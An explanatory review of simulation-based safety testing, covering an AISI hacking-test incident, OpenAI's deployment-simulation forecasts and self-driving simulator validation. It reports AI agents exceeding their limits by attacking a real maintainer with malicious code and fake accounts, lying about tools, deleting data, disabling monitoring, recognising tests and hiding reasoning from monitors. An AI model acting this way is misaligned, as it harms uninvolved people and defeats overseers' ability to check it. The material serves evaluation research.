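In July 2026, a staged test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, affected people who were not involved in it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models had to solve hacking challenges, such as finding protected data, in simulated computer networks. To measure the models' full abilities, the testers had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the models internet access.

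In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

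The test setup contributed to this. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by the permitted route. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. However, agents also took such actions in runs where the instructions were correct.

The environment combined simulated machines with the real internet, and Mythos 5 described the maintainer, a real person, as part of the exercise. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will recognize a staged scene. Similar cases appear in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

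### Replaying the incident

AISI couldn't repeat the attack on a real person to find out what would have stopped it, so Järviniemi and colleagues replayed it with imitated tools. During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They made up to 16 further edits stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They ran 25 continuations for each number of edits they tested. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

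Telling Mythos 5 that the target was real did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet with only about four edits, it usually said correctly, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding an explicit section telling it not to attack reduced the attacks to three in 25 runs.

The effect of telling a model that real people are involved also seems to depend on when it is told. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same events. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports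 that an explicit warning about harm to real people, added before the attack began, cut the 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when given evidence that the people were real. AISI's replays began when the model was about to submit the code, which may explain why the same kind of information had no effect in them.

The replays keep the history the same and change only the information the model has, so they are good evidence of how that information affects its behaviour at that stage. They are weaker evidence about real targets, because the maintainer's side of each replay was simulated too. But unlike most staged tests, they start from a recorded case in which the model attacked a real person, so its simulated behaviour at least matches its real behaviour there. The team chose that starting point because an attack followed, so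 25 out of 25 is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks people.

Mythos 5's belief that the maintainer was simulated doesn't seem to have come from weighing the evidence carefully. For example, the model took the maintainer's use of an AI coding assistant as a sign of staging, though many human developers use one. The team listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The team suspects that training for task completion favours conclusions that let a model continue the task. If that is right, a more realistic environment wouldn't necessarily stop a model from deciding that its targets are fake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. OpenAI has found in its internal traffic that models sometimes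 say this during ordinary work too.

The team also tested eight models in 100 new simulated hacking challenges, each starting after several failed attempts. This is how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
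| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Two of these models were also in the July runs, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. They rank in the same order in both sets of results, but two models are a very small sample, and the July figures count any unsanctioned action against outsiders.

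Both kinds of suspicion affect the rates in the table. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may be higher than it would be in a real challenge. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The team could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

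## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked after release

Staged tests rely on invented users and requests, and models often detect this. Developers can avoid most of the invention by starting from real users' past conversations. OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behavior in real use.

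### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how often GPT-5.4 will lie about what its tools returned. The method has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 reads each of these openings and writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
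4. The team adds any important finds to its list, fixes the instructions for the language model that grades the replies, and counts. If the grader flags 198 replies in 100,000, that is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader goes through real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the team compares the two rates.

The replay stops after one reply, so nobody has to simulate the user, and errors can't build up from turn to turn as they do in a long rollout. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

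The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and had identifying information removed. The study excludes business customers and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and the others were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

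The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered its main forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Directions and rates

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content, Challenging Prompts, consists of real messages that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 categories, so it can be compared with the simulation in 27 cases across the three changes of model. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of these cases and the standard test in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was correct in 12 and the standard test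 in seven.

Three of the standard test's six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so it predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the standard test in seven, a much smaller lead.

Before a release, a developer can only go by the changes the simulation predicts. In the same data, the simulation predicted that a rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and it got the direction right in ten of them. The predicted size of the change could still be far off. For example, the simulation predicted that the rate of self-harm failures would fall by more than 80% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the real rate only fell from 5.5 to 5.0 per 100,000 replies.

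These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
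| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. The forecast for lying about tools accurately predicted that the rate would triple. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model does sums with its web browser while behaving as if it were searching, was too low by a factor of 21. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than being too high.

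Across the 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because the most common behaviour is over a hundred times as frequent as the rarest, and common behaviours tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with real rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates, so reusing the old rates would have done almost as well by this measure.

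The team had registered the claim that its forecasts would beat this "no change" prediction. To test it, they scored each predicted rate p against the K flagged replies among N real ones:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the real count was less surprising given the prediction. On average, the simulation scored slightly worse than "no change". To see how much chance could explain, the team swapped the two methods' scores within categories in every possible way. About 66% of these swaps favoured the simulation at least as much as the real data did (p = 0.66), so the data don't support the claim that the simulation predicts better than "no change".

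The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Excluding fabricated facts would have made the simulation better than the "no change" forecast on average, but excluding lying about tools would have left it much further behind. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories. These included eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is not very surprising, since "no change" is wrong about those by definition, and only three of the other nine.

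The simulation did better against rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, with the lower error in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, Williams and colleagues don't count this result as confirmation, because after seeing the real rates they found and corrected a mistake that had made the estimates too weak. Before the correction, p was 0.006.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model write different things, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay openings from its own real conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

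forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2 openings / rate on GPT-5.4 openings) × (rate on GPT-5.4 openings / real rate)

The first factor compares two replays by the same model, so only the openings differ. The second compares a replay with real use, so it measures the effect of the environment, such as the software that generates the replies and the tools the model can call. The two factors can cancel, so if the old openings halve a rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

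The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which it has since corrected. It is encouraging that the environment was the main source of these errors, because a developer can measure environment errors before a release by replaying the current model's conversations, while changes in what users write only show up afterwards.

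More recent openings would probably help with those changes. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. But OpenAI may have caused some of that weekly variation by changing its instructions to the model.

Calculator hacking was also the method's main success at finding a new behaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that release. The forecast for GPT-5.4 shows that estimating how often a behaviour will occur is harder than detecting it.

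After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. A behaviour that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 replies would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is 0.5%. The team therefore concluded that no new kind was that common. This conclusion depends on the audit detecting any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and the evidence that it does comes from a single, fairly common behaviour.

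### Whether models notice a replay

Replays should be hard to recognize as tests, since everything before the new reply is real. Williams and colleagues tested this with real GPT-5.2 conversations, replays of them by GPT-5.2, and traditional evaluations, which included coding tasks, a mathematics competition and tests for scheming. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from real use or an evaluation. OpenAI reports that this copy classified 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of the real conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of each group of traditional evaluations.

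Traditional evaluations were often recognizable by their format, for example when a question looked like an exam question or the task asked for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations mistaken for evaluations mostly involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The team also had a monitor read the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that somebody was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment evaluations. It reasoned about how its work would be graded or overseen, which researchers call metagaming, in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of those runs. On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

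These are averages over mostly ordinary chats. The situations that matter most for safety are rare, and a model could recognize all of them as tests without noticeably changing the average. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue from another model's replies, which may be another clue that it is being tested.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and those calls can change files, start programs or send requests over a network. Nobody can rebuild everything they touched, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would be too risky.

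Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools, as in ToolEmu, but gave it four aids:

- It can read the original run, so if the new model makes the same call as the old one, it can return the same result, including a failure.
- It has a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where it can run commands.
- It can search a database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them.
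- It has read-only access to network services, so it can look up what a request would probably have returned.

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 continued tasks originally done by GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. Another copy of GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, saw the shared opening and the two endings in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four aids, about what guessing would give. The second figure is far above the rates that realism filters and repeated revision achieved for fully staged tests, though the judges and tasks were different.

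A rate near 50% means this judge found no reliable difference, but a better judge might. The rate is also a poor measure of realism in rare cases. A judge that guesses on 99% of pairs and spots the simulated ending every time in the other 1% would produce a rate of 49.5%. That 1% could include the runs in which an agent tries to delete a database, where realism matters most.

A realistic ending can also be wrong, since "permission denied" and a success message are equally believable replies to a deletion command. The simulator is most likely to give the correct result when the new model repeats the old model's steps, because it can copy the recorded results. It has to guess when the new model does something different, which includes any new misbehaviour.

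(The judge can also be too strict. If it recognizes simulated runs by the layout of a timestamp, the simulation may still be perfectly good for predicting what the agent does.)

Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks with the simulated tools, its rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. This tests the environment as the ChatGPT replays did, but with the old model, for which the recorded results are most useful.

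### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has since used replays in several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the ChatGPT replays "still experimental" because their biases were sometimes significant. In replayed coding tasks, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, such as treating existing work as its own. Nearly all of the misalignment was minor. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, still considered it backsliding, but acknowledged that the model's readiness to take aggressive actions might explain it.

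Nobody has properly checked the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5. By July 2026, when OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the company had changed its method so much that it could no longer fairly compare the forecasts with real rates. Developers who improve a simulator should keep a working copy of the old way of measuring, because earlier forecasts can't be checked without it.

In the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same conversation openings, and the forecast is the relative change in rates from the first model to the second. If the simulated environment halves both models' rates, the relative change is still correct. For ChatGPT, OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with a 40% increase in sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed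 content and 1.5 for misalignment.

For coding inside OpenAI, the simulation predicted that Sol would more often take "severity 3" actions, which a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking and disabling a monitoring system. When employees used Sol, the company's monitors detected increases of similar size. This is a second case in which real use confirmed a forecast, though the evidence is less detailed. Some of the openings came from employees' work with an almost finished version of Sol, which gave the simulation a better starting point than the old model's conversations alone.

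OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeated the coding comparison on 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for actions of severity 3 or higher, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but two other explanations are possible.

The first is evaluation awareness. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that the original traffic came from several models, and puts more weight on a test in which a judge mistook the replay for the real run in 42.6% of pairs. But Astra and Sol continued the same tasks with the same kind of simulated tools, so Astra does seem more inclined than Sol to suspect a test. Excluding every task in which either model showed such signs left a reduction of about 57%. This is somewhat reassuring, although the check would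 miss any suspicion that a model didn't put into words.

The second explanation is that some of Astra's misbehaviour may have become harder to detect. The monitor detects misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning is often shorter and less likely to include incriminating information than Sol's. The card doesn't estimate how much this contributed to the drop.

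Astra's rate in these replays was 0.063%, far lower than in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated hacking challenges, where it tried to attack outsiders in 32% of runs. But the two tests measure different things. Replays estimate how often a model misbehaves in the kind of work people already give it, while a staged test can put it under pressure that such work rarely creates.

### Replaying public conversations

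Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. Its makers gathered the chats in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their conversations. Three newer models each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of the chats.

The resulting rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

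The forecasts from WildChat were surprisingly good for such old data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that about two thirds of their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the replayed conversations at a rate similar to its rate after release. The errors were much larger in the categories most closely related to tool use, such as claiming to be working in the background, because WildChat contains little tool use.

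Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 conversation openings from WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, the tool that generates high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

One interpretation is that ordinary chats reveal how a model will behave when more is at stake. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious interpretation, that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as going along with bad requests or handling uncertainty poorly. The cautious interpretation seems at least as likely, since few WildChat conversations give a model any chance to sabotage something. Replacing the judge with another OpenAI model, o3, barely changed the ranking, but both judges could favour OpenAI's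 own models.

### Behaviour that replays miss

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at failures that occur about once in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of risky openings and then correcting for that choice. They also think red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail, is still necessary.

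Replaying more old conversations doesn't help forecast behaviour that depends on a new model's new abilities. People ask a model for what they think it can do, so conversations with an old model contain few requests that only the new one could fulfil. The forecasts so far have been for models fairly similar to their predecessors, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying the results to a sudden jump in what a model can do.

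Replaying a single reply also leaves out the new model's influence on the rest of the conversation. For example, a model might encourage a user's delusion a little more with every message. A replay would miss this gradual effect because the new model writes only the last reply, after the old model has written all the earlier ones.

Finally, comparing forecasts with real use can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes in both. If it missed half of all lies about tools, the forecast and the measured rate would both be half the true rate, so they would match. To detect this, people have to check a sample of the grader's decisions, including replies that it passed. If newer models write down less of their reasoning, even these people may miss deception that shows only there.

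## Automated driving: simulated tests, road records and the rules for accepting a simulator

Makers of self-driving cars rely heavily on simulation because fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to produce a meaningful number. The companies therefore can't check a forecast of fatal crashes as quickly as OpenAI, which could check its forecasts soon after a release because ChatGPT writes so many replies.

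### How far a car has to drive to prove itself

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the mileage in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving, or λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. At that rate, the chance of driving m miles without a death is about e^(−λm). To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no more deadly than human drivers, a company has to drive without a death until this chance falls to 5%:

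m = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance without a death. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on around 96 deaths, which would mean driving 8.8 billion miles.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. A good record with the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one, so road driving can't settle whether a new version is safe before its release.

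Simulation can reduce the road mileage needed to estimate a crash rate, because testers can split the rate into two parts. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the tested software crashes in one in 10,000 such cut-ins. Cut-ins then cause one crash per billion miles. Testers can get the first number fairly quickly from road data and the second from a simulator, where every run can start just before a cut-in.

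Any error in the simulator carries over into the result. If the simulated brakes work better than the real ones and the software really crashes in one out of 1,000 cut-ins, the estimate is too low by a factor of ten. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 3,000 real cut-ins without a crash. Staging that many on a test track would be a large but feasible programme, while encountering them on public roads would take 300 million miles of driving. The estimated total also leaves out any dangerous situation that nobody thought to simulate.

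### Replayed logs and reactive traffic

The simplest driving simulator replays a recorded trip with the tested software in control of one car. This works as long as the tested car does roughly what the recorded car did. For example, the recorded car might have been travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a van 30 metres behind it at the same speed. The tested software detects a child near the kerb and brakes at 3 m/s². The van keeps its recorded speed, so after t seconds the gap has shrunk by 1.5t² metres, and the van hits the car after about 4.5 seconds. Most real drivers would have slowed down, but the replay counts a crash against the more careful software.

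Replays can also be too easy. If a cyclist in the recording braked to let someone in, the cyclist brakes in every replay, so software that relies on other people giving way can still pass.

Developers can make the other road users react by giving them rules. A common one is the intelligent driver model, which Martin Treiber and colleagues published in 2000. It sets a following driver's acceleration to

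a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed they would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car in front and a their maximum acceleration. The desired gap s* is

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/[2√(ab)]

where s₀ is the gap they leave when stationary, T the time gap they like to keep, Δv how fast they are closing in and b a comfortable rate of braking. Take v₀ = 20 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s². If the van is still doing 15 m/s when the car has slowed to 12 and the gap is 28.5 metres, the rule makes the van brake at about 1.6 m/s².

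A simulated driver that follows this rule never looks at a phone, so the simulated traffic contains too few of the mistakes that a self-driving car has to handle. Models trained on recorded traffic can behave more like real people, but developers have to check how closely the models match real driving.

### How Waymo has compared simulated traffic with real traffic

In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, published a test of how closely simulated traffic matches real traffic. A traffic model receives about one second of a real recording and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 road users. The test compares these versions with the rest of the recording on measures such as speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. A model scores well if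 the real values were likely given the spread of its 32 versions. If a real driver slowed to 8 m/s, for example, a model whose versions range from 6 to 10 m/s scores well, while one that always keeps the driver at 15 m/s scores badly.

This is a sensible test because it rewards realistic variety as well as accuracy. However, each recording shows only how people reacted to what the recorded cars did, so the test can't check whether simulated drivers would react correctly to a car that did something else. Simulating those reactions is the main reason for using reactive traffic. The challenge is also a public contest for research models, so its scores don't validate the simulator that Waymo uses to approve its own software.

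Some of Waymo's other simulated results are harder to check. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects over 6.1 million miles. Of these, 18 happened on the road, and the other 29 came from simulations of what would have followed if the safety driver had not taken over. Including the simulated contacts is more honest than ignoring them, but the takeovers prevented the outcomes that would have shown whether the simulations were right.

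### Generated streets

The tested software also needs pictures from the car's cameras and distance measurements from its lidar, a sensor that uses laser pulses. Developers can reconstruct a street in 3D from a recorded trip and render new views of it. Waymo (2026) writes that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the sensors never recorded the street from there. If the recorded car stayed in its lane and the tested car turns into a side street, the recording may contain nothing to render. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which presents a world model for testing driving software in a closed loop, gives the same reason for generating scenes instead of reconstructing them.

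In February 2026, Waymo announced its own generator, the Waymo World Model. Waymo built it on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which had been trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar measurements as well as camera images. Engineers can change what the car does in a simulation, for example to find out whether it could safely have driven on instead of yielding. They can also change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or use words to change the time of day, the weather or the entire scene.

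The main addition is a wider range of situations. Most companies train their simulators only on their own road data, but Waymo can now generate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant on the road. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what its own sensors would have recorded. Waymo says this gives the highest degree of realism because it starts from real footage. That is plausible for the camera images, but an ordinary dashcam has no lidar, so the model has to generate all the lidar data. Waymo could test the generated lidar data by giving the model only the camera images from one of Waymo's own trips and comparing the result with the lidar recorded on that trip.

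Longer scenes, such as negotiating a narrow lane with an oncoming car, are still harder to keep stable. Waymo built a more efficient version of the model for these scenes and says it remains realistic, but the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out. Later that month, Waymo told Axios that internal benchmarks showed its highest level of realism so far, but again gave no figures (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, 2026).

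Raquel Urtasun, the founder of Waabi, a competitor, told Axios that its simulator scored 99.7% for realism in Waabi's own paired tests, which compare how the software drives in simulation and on the road. Paired tests are the right kind of evidence, but nearly all driving is uneventful, so a high overall score could hide errors in emergency braking.

There are hardly any real cases to compare with the simulated elephant and tornado. Waymo can still use these scenes to look for faults. If the simulated car drives towards the elephant, engineers can find out why and test for the fault on a track with a large dummy. If the simulated car stops, that is weak evidence that a real car would stop for a real elephant.

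### The road record and the freeway closures

Waymo's strongest safety evidence comes from real roads. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This mileage is enough to draw some conclusions about injury crashes but not about deaths, because at Kalra and Paddock's rate human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance. The average also covers many versions of the software and several kinds of road, so a fault that affects only one version or one kind of road could be hard to detect.

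Waymo's road record provides little evidence about the quality of its simulator, because good sensors, cautious driving rules or lessons from real trips could all make a car safe even if the simulator were mediocre. To test the simulator, Waymo would have to use it to predict how a new version of the driving software will behave, then compare the prediction with what happens on the road, as OpenAI did with its replays. Waymo could start with hard braking and minor contacts, since a large fleet produces enough of them to check a prediction quickly. Wrong predictions would be a clear warning about the simulator, though correct ones wouldn't guarantee that it also gets serious crashes right.

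A driverless fleet can have a good crash record and still have a serious fault, as happened with Waymo in autumn 2026. According to Fortune, several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted, so these failures would not count in a comparison of injury crashes.

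Testing didn't prevent this, even though a construction closure is far more ordinary than a tornado. Waymo may never have simulated a closure of this kind, which would be a gap in its choice of scenarios. The software may have passed a simulated closure and failed the real one, which would be a false clearance. Or the tests may have revealed the problem and the company underestimated how much it mattered. Only the second explanation would count against the simulator's fidelity, and the public reports don't show which one is right.

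### Better images, worse control

Oefinger and colleagues' five levels of evidence run from a plausible-looking world to a measured correlation with real outcomes. They tested the lower levels on two open driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They argue that world models reverse the usual situation, in which engineers use a trusted simulator to judge an untrusted driving program. A learned simulator is itself unproven. It has learned mostly from recordings of ordinary human driving, so its predictions have least support when the tested program does something human drivers rarely do.

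The team gave each model 400 short scenes, each with a command, divided equally among eight manoeuvres such as curving left or stopping. A separate program, trained to recognize manoeuvres and paths in driving videos, then identified what the car did in each generated video.

| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Same, with a measure more sensitive to motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
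| Videos that show the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos that end within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average error of at most half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. A developer who chose by image quality would therefore pick the worse simulator for testing a driving program. With 400 scenes per model, the difference between 33% and 54% is too large to be due to chance.

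Both results are well above the 12.5% that a model would get by ignoring the commands, so both models reach the second level (level 1). They are still poor in practice. Even Epona performed the wrong manoeuvre almost half the time, and 3.2 seconds at 50 km/h covers only about 44 metres. Both models were particularly bad at starting and stopping, which is worrying because braking prevents many crashes.

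The comparison has some weaknesses. The recognition program's own errors average 0.77 metres on real videos. The team also used existing Vista videos but generated Epona's through an adapter it had written. Comparing only two models can show that image quality and control sometimes diverge, but not how often.

More importantly, the test measured only whether the simulated car followed its commands. A car can follow its path perfectly while the pedestrians around it react in ways no real pedestrian would. For level 2, developers also have to compare such reactions with real ones and detect situations outside the simulator's training, for which no standard method exists yet. Level 3 requires records of real failures, such as trips where a safety driver took over, but these records are scarce.

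Developers can probably measure some of a generative simulator's reality gap by testing it against held-back recordings of unusual events, or by staging the same situation in simulation and on a track, as Fremont and colleagues did with their pedestrian dummy. Oefinger and colleagues call the gap immeasurable because no recordings exist of the futures the simulator generates. That seems too strong as a general claim, but it is correct for scenes that nobody can record or stage.

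### The UN rules for virtual tests

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two documents, which GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The first is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The second also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

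An automated car has to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The rules set few pass/fail tests for this. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and its evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and real roads.

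UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* explains that virtual testing tools have to meet strict credibility criteria before their results can support the safety case. The criteria apply to the whole toolchain, meaning all the programs and data that make up the simulation. Europe already had rules of this kind. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, includes criteria for judging validation results from virtual toolchains. Under that regulation, manufacturers have to address five properties:

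- Capability is what the simulation can do, and what risks come with using it.
- Accuracy is how well it reproduces real measurements.
- Correctness is whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- Usability is what training and experience its users need.
- Fitness for purpose is whether it suits the car being assessed and the conditions in which that car will drive.

To show that a simulator is accurate, a manufacturer has to state what it compares, how close the match must be and which conditions the comparison covers. If it wants to use simulated emergency stops as evidence, it might compare simulated and real stopping distances on wet and dry tracks and state the largest acceptable difference. It also has to describe the remaining uncertainty. These requirements follow Sargent's principle that a model is valid only for a stated purpose.

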